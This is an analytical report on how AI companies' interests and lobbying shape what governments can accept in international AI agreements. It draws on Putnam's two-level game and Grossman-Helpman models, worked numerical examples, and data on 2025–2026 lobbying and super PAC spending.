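# How technology companies shape what governments will accept in AI agreements

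## How domestic approval limits what a government can agree to abroad

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) include binding treaties, non-binding declarations, and arrangements for testing AI systems or reporting accidents with them. An agreement changes little until people at home approve it and carry it out, and companies carry out much of what AI agreements require. A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI models, design the processors that run them, and own the data centres that house those processors. When a government promises another government to limit, test or inspect AI, the promise covers these companies' property and work, so what the companies support or resist affects how much the government can promise.

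*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) provides the usual framework for this problem. It describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other governments and with groups at home at the same time. In this metaphor, a leader sits at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, officials from domestic agencies, spokespeople for interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other, and the leader cannot give the two tables different outcomes for long. John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, reportedly said that a negotiation between two parties usually takes three agreements, "one across the table and one on each side of the table".

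### Ratification and the win-set

Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs in order to take effect, not just the parliamentary vote that the word usually refers to. A two-thirds vote of the US Senate on a treaty is one example. Another is how trade unions in a debtor country respond when their government has promised austerity to the International Monetary Fund. If the unions withhold the cooperation that the programme needs, ratification has failed without a vote. Ratification also does not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty.

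Putnam's central term is the win-set, which is the set of all possible international agreements that would win enough support at home to be approved and carried out. Each country can only approve or reject an agreement, because both must approve the same text. A legislature that amends the text has in effect rejected it, unless the other side accepts the change. A deal is therefore possible only where the two win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

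Negotiators who expect opposition at home often drop a proposal early or never make it, so it is never formally rejected. This makes domestic influence hard to document, because the most effective objections may never lead to a failed vote.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator resist pressure by saying, "I would accept this, but my legislature never would." During the Panama Canal treaty talks, the US secretary of state reminded the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam shows both effects on a single line, which is easier to follow with invented numbers.

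Suppose countries X and Y are negotiating how many days' notice international inspectors must give before they enter a data centre. X wants no notice, and Y wants 100 days. X's legislature would approve anything up to 60 days, and Y's would approve anything from 30 days upwards. Any figure from 30 to 60 could pass in both countries, and if the negotiators choose the midpoint of that range, they settle on 45. Now suppose data-centre owners in Y persuade enough legislators to reject anything below 50 days, and later anything below 70.

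| Least notice Y's legislature will accept | Most notice X's legislature will accept | Deals that both would approve | Result if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 30 to 60 days | 45 days |
| 50 days | 60 days | 50 to 60 days | 55 days |
| 70 days | 60 days | none | no agreement |

The first round of pressure gets Y better terms, and the second leaves it with nothing. (Splitting the difference is a convenience for the arithmetic. Putnam's diagram fixes the range of possible deals and leaves open where in that range the negotiators land.)

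Y's negotiator would stop short of 60 if she knew that 60 was X's limit, but she may well not know. According to Putnam, the participants in one of the most successful economic summits of the 1970s were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, and every negotiator has a reason to make the home legislature sound stricter than it is. A true warning can therefore be mistaken for a bluff. The data-centre owners may not mind the breakdown. If they really want no inspections, the last row of the table is their best outcome.

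A government can also misjudge its own legislature, sign an agreement, and then fail to carry it out. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. In his classic example, American negotiators in the 1960s trade round agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a US customs rule, but Congress then declined to do so. Fear that this will happen again can prevent a deal, just as fear of cheating can.

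### What makes a win-set large or small

The first of Putnam's three determinants is what domestic groups want and which coalitions they can form. The less a group at home would lose if the talks failed, which Putnam calls the cost of no agreement, the less it will concede. He compares this to a strike, where workers from households with two wages should be readier to walk out than sole breadwinners. He expects self-sufficient countries, whose citizens mostly lose little when talks fail, to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in the ones they do make. The United States and China look like such countries in AI. They hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel's report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This reasoning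 holds only while both countries would lose little from failed talks, and an AI accident that crossed borders would increase that loss for both, regardless of their computing power.

When an agreement mainly helps or hurts a few groups, those groups have special influence on the result because they join the debate and most other people stay out of it. Disagreement at home can sometimes help a negotiator, since a public divided between two rival deals may leave more room for an agreement than a united one.

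The second determinant of the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval, is a country's political institutions. A two-thirds rule gives a smaller win-set than a simple majority, because 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set. Putnam also describes a 1974 US trade law that promised an up-or-down vote in Congress on any finished agreement and set up committees of private-sector advisers. The committees brought interest groups close enough to the talks to see what would have to be given up to meet their demands.

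The third factor is the negotiators' strategies. A leader can buy support with side-payments, as President Carter did when he offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal. A concession's value depends on how many votes it brings in, so a small favour to an undecided group can be worth more than a large one to a group that has already made up its mind. A leader can also refuse a deal that would have passed. Putnam thinks Woodrow Wilson did this in 1919, when most senators would have approved the Versailles Treaty with reservations that Britain and France could accept.

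Negotiators can also combine separate issues into a package. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to spend more to stimulate its economy, the United States agreed to lift price controls on domestic oil, and Japan promised to pursue faster growth. In each country a minority already wanted what the other governments were demanding, and the summit gave that minority the influence it had lacked. In Japan the minority included business interests, while in West Germany the business and banking community opposed the stimulus. The theory therefore does not imply that companies naturally oppose agreement, and pressure from them can widen or shrink a win-set.

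### Why companies count without a vote

Companies don't vote on treaties, but they can still be ratifiers in Putnam's sense. Like the unions in the debtor country, they can have this role because the government has agreed to something that it needs them to do.

An AI treaty would mostly concern private property, whereas an arms control treaty mostly concerns missiles and bases that belong to the state. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of earlier security agreements, points out that checking the other side's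 compliance with an AI treaty might require on-site inspectors with access to code and data centres. It also notes that countries will differ in how much intrusion they tolerate, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is.

An AI rule needs a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, and most of the people who know whether a given threshold makes sense work for the companies it would bind. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, size, data volume and training time of several of their largest systems. Outsiders therefore have less information for checking a company's advice. Meanwhile, industry's share of the witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the share of neutral academics has fallen steeply, according to a report on the same Stanford survey by SiliconANGLE (2026),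 a technology news site. These figures measure access to legislators, but not whether the testimony changed anyone's mind.

The comparison with unions has limits, because governments can and do overrule companies. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and for a time the company could not sell it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. But an agreement with inspections would need companies to explain their training methods, open their buildings and keep doing so for years. That is harder to compel than a halt to sales, which takes only one order.

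Unlike most domestic groups, companies can also take part in the domestic politics of several countries at once. Putnam noticed this with mining firms, which both their home government and the government of the country with the minerals might consult in private. A large AI company can likewise advise officials in Washington and Brussels when the two are negotiating with each other.

### What each kind of company stands to lose or gain

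"Big Tech" is too coarse a category here, because the companies sell different things.

A frontier developer trains the most capable models and sells access to them, both to individual subscribers and to businesses that build the models into their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it under commitments made long in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its customers are free to leave, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a slowdown in demand would squeeze its margins hard. A rule that delays a release or limits training therefore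 reduces a developer's income without reducing its bills. The loss is smaller if every rival faces the same rule, so a developer may have a real interest in common rules. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would take part in slowing development only if the whole industry did, though it would accept resident outside evaluators even if other companies did not. Inspection is also awkward for developers because a visitor who reads the training code learns what the company has stopped publishing.

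A cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle, rents out computing power at scale. A duty to test models before release hardly affects that business, but a limit on how much computing power anyone may use for training would directly cap demand for its product. Export limits can restrict where a provider builds and which customers it serves. Inspections would bring outsiders into buildings where equipment is running other customers' work. However, identical rules in many countries would be cheaper for a provider to follow than a different set in each.

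A chipmaker designs or makes the processors. Nvidia, the largest, took in $115.8 billion in the three months to late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. More than half of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A chipmaker can therefore lose sales under any rule that makes its customers build less, even if the rule never mentions chips. Its most direct exposure is to export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. That is a large market to lose, but the loss doesn't seem to threaten the company's survival, since its sales doubled in a year. An American developer may welcome the same controls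 if they slow its Chinese competitors. Inspection could also affect chipmakers, since one proposal for checking an agreement relies on processors that automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code, and somebody would have to design those.

Some firms belong in more than one of these groups. Google trains frontier models, rents out computing power and designs its own processors. SpaceX trains models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. A policy position that looks odd for a model developer may make sense if the firm also has a cloud business.

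These interests are inferred from what the companies sell. Managers can act against them out of conviction or to protect a reputation, and only the record of particular negotiations can show whether they did.

### Where governments negotiate over AI

Talks on AI go on in several places at once, with different members and different degrees of obligation.

- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the European Union, produced a treaty on AI in 2024. The Biden administration supported it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.
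- The G7, a group of large advanced economies, runs a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France, the leaders held a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.
- The G20, which adds large emerging economies, welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019.
- The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, open to all 193 member states. The United States had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI the previous September and stayed away from the launch, which Microsoft and Meta attended, CSIS notes. It took part in Geneva at working level.
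- Trade talks now take in AI too. American and Chinese officials met in New York in September 2026 to prepare possible deals on trade, AI and critical minerals together, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Putnam's point about packages applies: once the subjects share a table, a government can give ground on one to gain on another.
- The United States and China also have a separate channel. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a means of alerting each other to serious incidents, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their presidents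 met again in Shenzhen that month with AI chips and export controls still in dispute, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported.

The United States and China have also each gathered their own group. The US-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for processors and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization had 29.

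Most of what researchers and journalists have documented about company influence on these talks concerns American and European governments, and there is little evidence on Chinese companies. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed expert meeting in July 2026 at which participants saw a gap between Chinese state policy, which stresses using AI across the economy, and Chinese industry, which talks about superintelligence much as American firms do. Participants also thought that commercial pressure was making China's approach to openness more mixed, with companies releasing models in stages. These are anonymous impressions, and none of them shows that a company's demand shaped a Chinese negotiating position. Putnam's framework allows for such influence, since ratification in his sense does not depend on elections, but there is too little public evidence so far to tell how much of it there is.

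## A model of how lobbying changes what a government will accept

Putnam presented the two-level game as a metaphor and hoped others would turn it into a mathematical model. The economists Grossman and Helpman did this for tariffs in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (1995). Their reasoning shows in which direction and how far a lobby can push a government, and most of it applies to any agreement that costs some companies money and benefits other people.

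### What the government maximises

The model has two countries. In each, the owners of some industries have organised a lobby and the owners of others haven't. The lobbies move first. Each one lets its own government know how much campaign money it will give for every policy the government might choose: perhaps nothing for a tariff of zero, a little for 5% and more for 10%. Nobody writes this schedule down as a contract, but the politicians know roughly what to expect. The government then picks the policy that makes G as large as possible:

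G = sum of contributions + a × public welfare

Public welfare here means the standard of living of everyone in the country, including the owners of the lobbying industries. Politicians care about it because voters who are doing well tend to re-elect them, and they care about contributions because campaigns cost money. The number a is the value they place on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is 3, a policy that costs the public $1 million has to bring in more than $3 million in contributions before the government will adopt it. If a is zero, only contributions count, and if a is very large, they have almost no effect on policy.

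Grossman and Helpman show that, for small changes around the policy the government chooses, each lobby adjusts its offer by exactly what the change is worth to its members. The government therefore acts as if it counted lobby members' income twice, once as part of public welfare (with weight a) and once through the offers (with weight 1). A dollar for a lobby member counts twice as much as a dollar for anyone else when a is 1, and a third more when a is 3.

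The contributions in the model are campaign donations, and the evidence behind the model comes from the United States. Where donations matter less, the contributions term could stand for other help that politicians value, such as a public endorsement.

### Trade wars and trade talks

Grossman and Helpman use "trade war" to mean that each government sets its tariffs alone and ignores the harm to people abroad. The resulting tariff has two parts. One comes from lobbying and is larger when the industry produces a lot relative to imports and when a is small. The other comes from market power, because a country that buys a large share of the world's supply can push down the price it pays by taxing imports.

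In trade talks, the two governments choose both countries' policies together, and the lobbies tie their offers to the whole deal. The model assumes that the governments settle on terms where neither could raise its own G without lowering the other's. Those terms are efficient for the two governments, but not necessarily for voters. The market-power part of the tariff disappears because it only moved money from one country to the other and wasted some of it. The lobbying part remains, but an industry's lobby in one country now works against the same industry's lobby in the other. If the two are equally strong, their effects cancel out, and prices and profits are the same as under free trade.

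This cancelling depends on the two lobbies wanting opposite things, as they usually do over tariffs, but over regulation they may want the same thing. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, find that producers in different countries tend to agree about product standards, which govern what a product must be like, and to disagree about process standards, which govern how producers make it. Strong lobbies then push agreements on product standards towards too little regulation, which leaves people worse off, while agreements on process standards come out tighter and people gain. AI rules fit this division only loosely. A safety test that every model must pass before sale in a given market looks like a product standard, so developers everywhere might lobby together to weaken it. A limit on training inside one country looks more like a process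 standard, since it burdens that country's developers and helps their foreign rivals.

Grossman and Helpman also consider lobbies that can give money to politicians in both countries. During trade talks, every industry then spends its whole budget on the government with the lower a, wherever the industry is located. By this logic, an AI company with offices in Washington and Brussels would concentrate its lobbying on whichever government is easier to influence, and that government would then press the company's demand in the talks.

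### An example with numbers

A win-set consists of the agreements a government would accept, so the simplest case to model is a yes-or-no decision on one agreement. *The Politics of Free Trade Agreements* (Grossman and Helpman, 1993) does this for trade deals. Each lobby offers the government money to sign or to refuse, depending on which it prefers, and never offers more than it stands to gain. The government signs if the contributions for signing, plus public welfare under the agreement multiplied by the weight *a*, at least equal the contributions for refusing, plus *a* times public welfare without the agreement.

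Suppose a government is considering an AI agreement of strictness x, where a higher x means more safety tests before a company may release a model. Compared with no agreement, the agreement changes public welfare by 8x − x². This change peaks at 16 when x is 4, falls back to zero when x is 8, and is negative after that. With no lobby, the government accepts any strictness from 0 to 8.

Now suppose that AI companies lose 3x and offer up to that amount for a refusal. (Public welfare already includes their loss, so the offer makes it count a second time.) The government accepts x if

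a(8x − x²) − 3x ≥ 0

With a = 1, this simplifies to x(5 − x) ≥ 0, so the win-set shrinks to the range from 0 to 5. At x = 6, the country as a whole would gain 12, but the companies would lose 18. They would pay up to 18 to block the agreement, but without a rival lobby they need to offer only slightly more than the 12 that the government would give up. The government therefore turns down an agreement that would have left the country better off.

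Then a second group, perhaps firms that sell testing services, starts lobbying and gains 2x from the agreement. The condition becomes x(7 − x) ≥ 0, and the government accepts any strictness from 0 to 7. If the foreign government insists on a strictness of at least 6, the talks succeed without lobbying, fail when only the first group lobbies, and succeed when both do.

The result changes if the government cares more about the public. With a = 3 and only the first lobby, the condition is 3x(7 − x) ≥ 0, so the government accepts anything from 0 to 7. If the foreign minimum is 4, the lobby can't stop the deal and only rules out the strictest versions.

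| Who lobbies | a | Home government accepts | Foreign minimum | Deals both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 0 to 8 | 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Companies that lose 3x | 1 | 0 to 5 | 6 | none |
| Those companies, and a group that gains 2x | 1 | 0 to 7 | 6 | 6 to 7 |
| Nobody | 3 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 4 to 8 |
| Companies that lose 3x | 3 | 0 to 7 | 4 | 4 to 7 |

Lobbying narrows a win-set when it removes agreements the government would otherwise have accepted, and widens it when it adds new ones. Widening isn't always good for the public. If the testing firms lobbied alone with a = 1, the government would accept any agreement up to 10, including agreements between 8 and 10 that do more harm than good.

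Lobbying can also shift a win-set, making some agreements unacceptable and others acceptable. In the 1993 paper's example, leaving a few politically sensitive industries out of a free trade agreement can make it acceptable when the full version was not. An AI treaty that exempts some kind of model could win approval for the same reason. To an outside observer, a shift can look much like the case in the last row of the table, where the win-set has only narrowed but in practice the result is a deal on different terms.

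Lobbying can lead to terms that are better for the public. If the negotiators in the last two rows settle halfway between their positions, lobbying moves the result from 6 to 5.5, and public welfare rises from 12 to 13.75, because the foreign government was pushing for stricter terms than were good for the home country. Grossman and Helpman noticed a similar effect in trade wars. A government that neglects the public interest may accidentally serve its voters well, because foreigners believe that it will fight for its industries.

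All of this depends on knowing the public welfare curve, which nobody knows for AI. Maggi and Ossa (2021) point out that even agreements on ordinary regulation are harder for economists to judge than agreements on tariffs, because governments regulate for more reasons than protecting producers. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is would draw different curves, so they would disagree about whether a lobby had blocked a good treaty or a bad one.

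### When the public or the industry is divided

The second group in the example helped because it wanted what the first group opposed. A split between supporters of two rival agreements can also help. Putnam shows why with an example in which the agreements are called A and B and a simple majority decides.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | no agreement | B |
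| 45% | B | no agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | no agreement |

If the negotiators agree to A, the first and last groups vote for it and it passes with 55%. B would also pass with 55%, so the negotiators can sign whichever one the other country will accept. Now suppose the public is much more united, with 90% having the preferences in the first row and 10% having those in the last. A passes unanimously and B gets only 10%, so if the other country will accept only B, there is no deal.

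Either agreement can pass only because the 10% in the middle prefer both A and B to no agreement. If they preferred no agreement, A and B would each get 45% and fail. A split in the AI industry, such as the one between Nvidia and some of its customers over export controls, helps a negotiator only if enough people would accept either agreement over none.

Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, find that cooperation becomes less likely as a government becomes more divided. But the legislature does better under the agreements that are still reached, which fits Putnam's point that a hard-to-please legislature improves the terms.

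### Lobbies as sources of information

The lobbies described so far influence governments only by offering them something. In Milner and Rosendorff's model, domestic lobbies also inform legislators about a treaty they have to vote on without full information. Their information makes cooperation more likely, especially where it would otherwise have failed. Milner's 1997 book, *Interests, Institutions, and Information*, develops the idea and treats interest groups as endorsers.

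An endorsement can be informative even when everyone knows that the group giving it is biased. A senator may be unable to tell whether the computing threshold in an AI treaty would hamper ordinary businesses, but know that a certain cloud provider dislikes regulation. If that company supports the treaty, she can infer that the burden is probably light, and she may vote for a text that she would otherwise have rejected as too risky. If she worries instead that the treaty is too weak, the same endorsement should make her more suspicious, and she would learn more from a safety group's endorsement. Her inference that the burden is light fails if the company has a motive she doesn't know about, such as hurting a competitor that the threshold would burden more.

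Companies can therefore make an agreement easier to approve without paying anyone or changing a word of it.

### Lobbying against ratification

Grossman and Helpman treat the government as a single decision-maker, but *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying* (Buzard 2016) divides it into an executive and a legislature. The president or prime minister negotiates the agreement, and then a lobby tries to persuade the legislature to reject it. The legislature is more sympathetic to the industry than the negotiators are, as Congress has been on trade since the Second World War. The negotiators know this and write the agreement with the lobby's reaction in mind.

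In Buzard's numerical example, the negotiators would like a tariff of zero, and the legislature would like 0.05 if nobody lobbied it. The negotiators agree on 0.106 because that is just high enough to make a campaign against the agreement not worth its cost to the lobby. At 0.105, the lobby would have spent money and the legislature would have rejected the deal. At 0.106, the lobby spends nothing and the agreement passes. The threat of lobbying set the tariff, but someone who looked only at lobbying records would see no spending and might conclude that the industry had no influence.

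In this version everyone can predict how the legislature will vote. Buzard then makes the vote uncertain. When the vote is very uncertain, the negotiators risk a tariff of 0.078, the lobby spends a little, and the agreement has about an even chance of breaking down.

The argument offers an explanation for why a government that seems to value public welfare highly grants costly protection to industries that spend little on lobbying. Economists who have fitted Grossman and Helpman's model to American data estimate that the US government values public welfare at least 20 times as much as contributions. If a is 20, a dollar for a lobby member counts for only 5% more than a dollar for anyone else. Yet trade protection cost the United States at least $8 billion a year in the mid-1980s, while lobbying on trade came to only about $200 million a year around 2000. Buzard argues that some of the lobbies'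 influence never appears as spending, because negotiators give way in advance. About 15% of industries get protection without any visible lobbying, which is consistent with her explanation. However, she doesn't test it against data, and a lobby that spends nothing may have no influence.

Some companies would do better if an agreement collapsed, which complicates enforcement. A second paper, *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements and Lobbying* (Buzard 2016), looks at agreements with no outside enforcer, where each country complies because the other would otherwise retaliate. A longer punishment is normally a better deterrent, but it also gives an industry that earns more during a trade war more reason to provoke a breach. The best punishment is therefore often a limited one, and it gets shorter as the lobby gets stronger. If an AI agreement released everyone from its limits for five years after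 any violation, a developer held back by the limits would have a reason to want a violation.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out structural power, the influence a company has because a government depends on its investment, jobs or technology, whether or not the company lobbies. Grossman and Helpman assume that each industry's special resources are fixed in amount and stay in their own country, so no company can threaten to leave. A real government might soften a rule because it fears losing a data centre, even if nobody has offered it anything.

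The model also leaves out expertise. Its government knows exactly how each policy would affect public welfare, whereas a real official may depend on the companies for technical advice. A company can then change the official's estimate of public welfare instead of adding a contribution. Accurate advice improves the official's decision, but a government will follow slanted advice even if it places a very high weight, a, on public welfare.

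A government may also already agree with the companies. It may want its AI industry to grow quickly for military reasons, or to stay ahead of China, and the formula has no separate term for such motives. Anyone who fitted the model to that government's decisions would conclude that the government had sold the policies that favour companies.

Finally, the model treats the set of organised industries as fixed. *Domestic Politics and International Organizations* (Bowen, Broz and Schneider, 2025), a review of research on how domestic politics shapes international bodies, allows for policy to change who has resources and which coalitions can form later. An AI agreement that entrenched today's largest developers would make them stronger lobbyists when the agreement came up for revision.

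### Three tests of influence

Researchers can rarely measure *a*, and they almost never see what a company offered. They can use process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through dated documents, meetings and drafts, and ask three questions about the decision.

The first test is whether the government's position changed after the lobbying. This requires a record of what the government wanted beforehand, such as an early draft or a negotiating mandate. A change after the lobbying is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove much alone, since an election or a new minister may have come in the same month. The test also misses the cases Buzard describes, in which negotiators anticipated the objection and wrote a softer first draft.

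The second is whether the final text matches what the company asked for. A match on a general aim, such as "supporting innovation", is weak evidence because nearly everyone states that aim. A match on an unusual exemption or an exact number that only one company had proposed is much stronger evidence. Even then, it helps to check which of the company's requests failed, because a company that makes 40 requests will see some of them in the text by chance.

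The third is whether the government would have wanted the same thing anyway. This is the hardest because it concerns something that didn't happen. For example, Grossman and Helpman cite a finding by the economist Robert Baldwin that members of Congress were more likely to vote against the 1974 Trade Act if they had received more money from unions that opposed it. The unions may have changed some votes, or they may have given to members who already agreed with them. Useful evidence includes what officials said in private before the companies began lobbying, and what similar governments did without pressure from the same companies.

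Politicians can also make the answer harder to find. At the Bonn summit in 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted as if other governments were forcing him into a stimulus. Only his closest advisers knew that he favoured it. A leader who never wanted an AI treaty could similarly claim that industry's objections prevented one. Even insiders may disagree about why their own government acted. After Japan promised faster growth at Bonn, a finance ministry official attributed the promise 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty.

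## Lobbying budgets, campaign money and advisory posts

In Grossman and Helpman's model, a lobby tells its government how much it would contribute for each policy. Real companies leave no record of such offers, so outsiders have to rely on lobbying reports, election groups' accounts and council membership lists. These records show who had access to officials and roughly what it cost, but seldom what the officials did differently afterwards. They contain very little directly about international agreements.

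### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter who paid them, how much, and which subjects they raised. Each report gives one total for all its subjects, so Microsoft's doesn't show how much went to lobbying on AI and how much to lobbying on tax. Any figure for "AI lobbying" therefore depends on what the person counting chose to include. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses a broad count and estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying firms received $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier.

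Counting by company avoids the question of what is AI-related, but takes in everything else the company lobbies about. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, gives these figures for federal lobbying from April to June 2026:

| Company | Spending, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
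| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the following quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The companies that depend most on AI spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government.

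The two watchdogs seem to count spending differently. Issue One's figures for those three companies add up to $4.4 million for the second quarter. POGO reports that their spending rose 23% to $7.5 million, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. POGO may be adding fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Because the gap is so large, the upward trend is more reliable than any single total.

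Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The usual figure for the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels is €151 million a year. Two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated it from declarations in the EU's transparency register. Their total rose by 55.6% in four years, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and then €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figure covers lobbying on every subject, including online platforms and competition law. It also includes spending by trade associations such as DIGITALEUROPE, as The Brussels Times noted. The 2023 total covered 651 companies and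 associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023).

According to a newer figure from the same two groups, large technology companies spent €73 million on EU lobbying in 2026, nearly 60% more than in 2020 (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). This is far below the groups' earlier figure but doesn't show a fall in spending, because it comes from a ranking of the biggest spenders in all industries, whose previous edition left out anyone declaring €1 million or less. Among the technology companies, Meta spent the most at €10 million, followed by Amazon with €9 million and Apple with €8 million.

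Some of this money pays for meetings with officials. One person interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Another said that industry accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023.

By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI. Most of the subjects on the agenda are domestic, and export controls are the main exception. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the spring of 2026, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department and members of both chambers of Congress. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so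 the company was lobbying officials whose decisions affect what the United States can offer China. The lobbying filings don't show whether those officials changed their minds.

### Election groups in the 2026 midterms

American companies and their owners can also spend money on elections. A super PAC, a type of political action committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't give them money or plan its spending with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to such groups and related nonprofits at over $180 million before the midterms. That total includes money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

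The larger network is Leading the Future, which raised $125 million with its affiliates in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its main donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. The network says it wants a national regulatory framework for AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

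Public First, the rival network, backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. The group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong safeguards. It also supports export controls on AI chips, which come closer to foreign policy than any other main aim of either network.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in a US House district. Public First supported him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost in June. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of federal election records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The analysis also found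 that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not answer a request for comment.

A group's influence is hard to judge from its win record, because it can choose to back likely winners. A tally posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) shows that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries by that point, while one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Jessica Steinmann in Texas, one of Leading the Future's early successes, had both $500,000 of its money and President Trump's endorsement. Bores's defeat is also hard to interpret. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against seeing it as simply the result of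 super PAC money, and Bores himself said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

The general election went worse. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by 26 October and still had $34 million. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, and so did the groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but candidates in close races may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

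Some companies and executives also gave directly to candidates, and winning the race can't have been the main purpose of all those gifts. House Speaker Mike Johnson, whose seat forecasters rated as safely Republican, received $108,887 from AI companies and executives, according to Citation Needed (2026), a project that tracks technology money in politics. A donor who expected him to win anyway might still want access to him.

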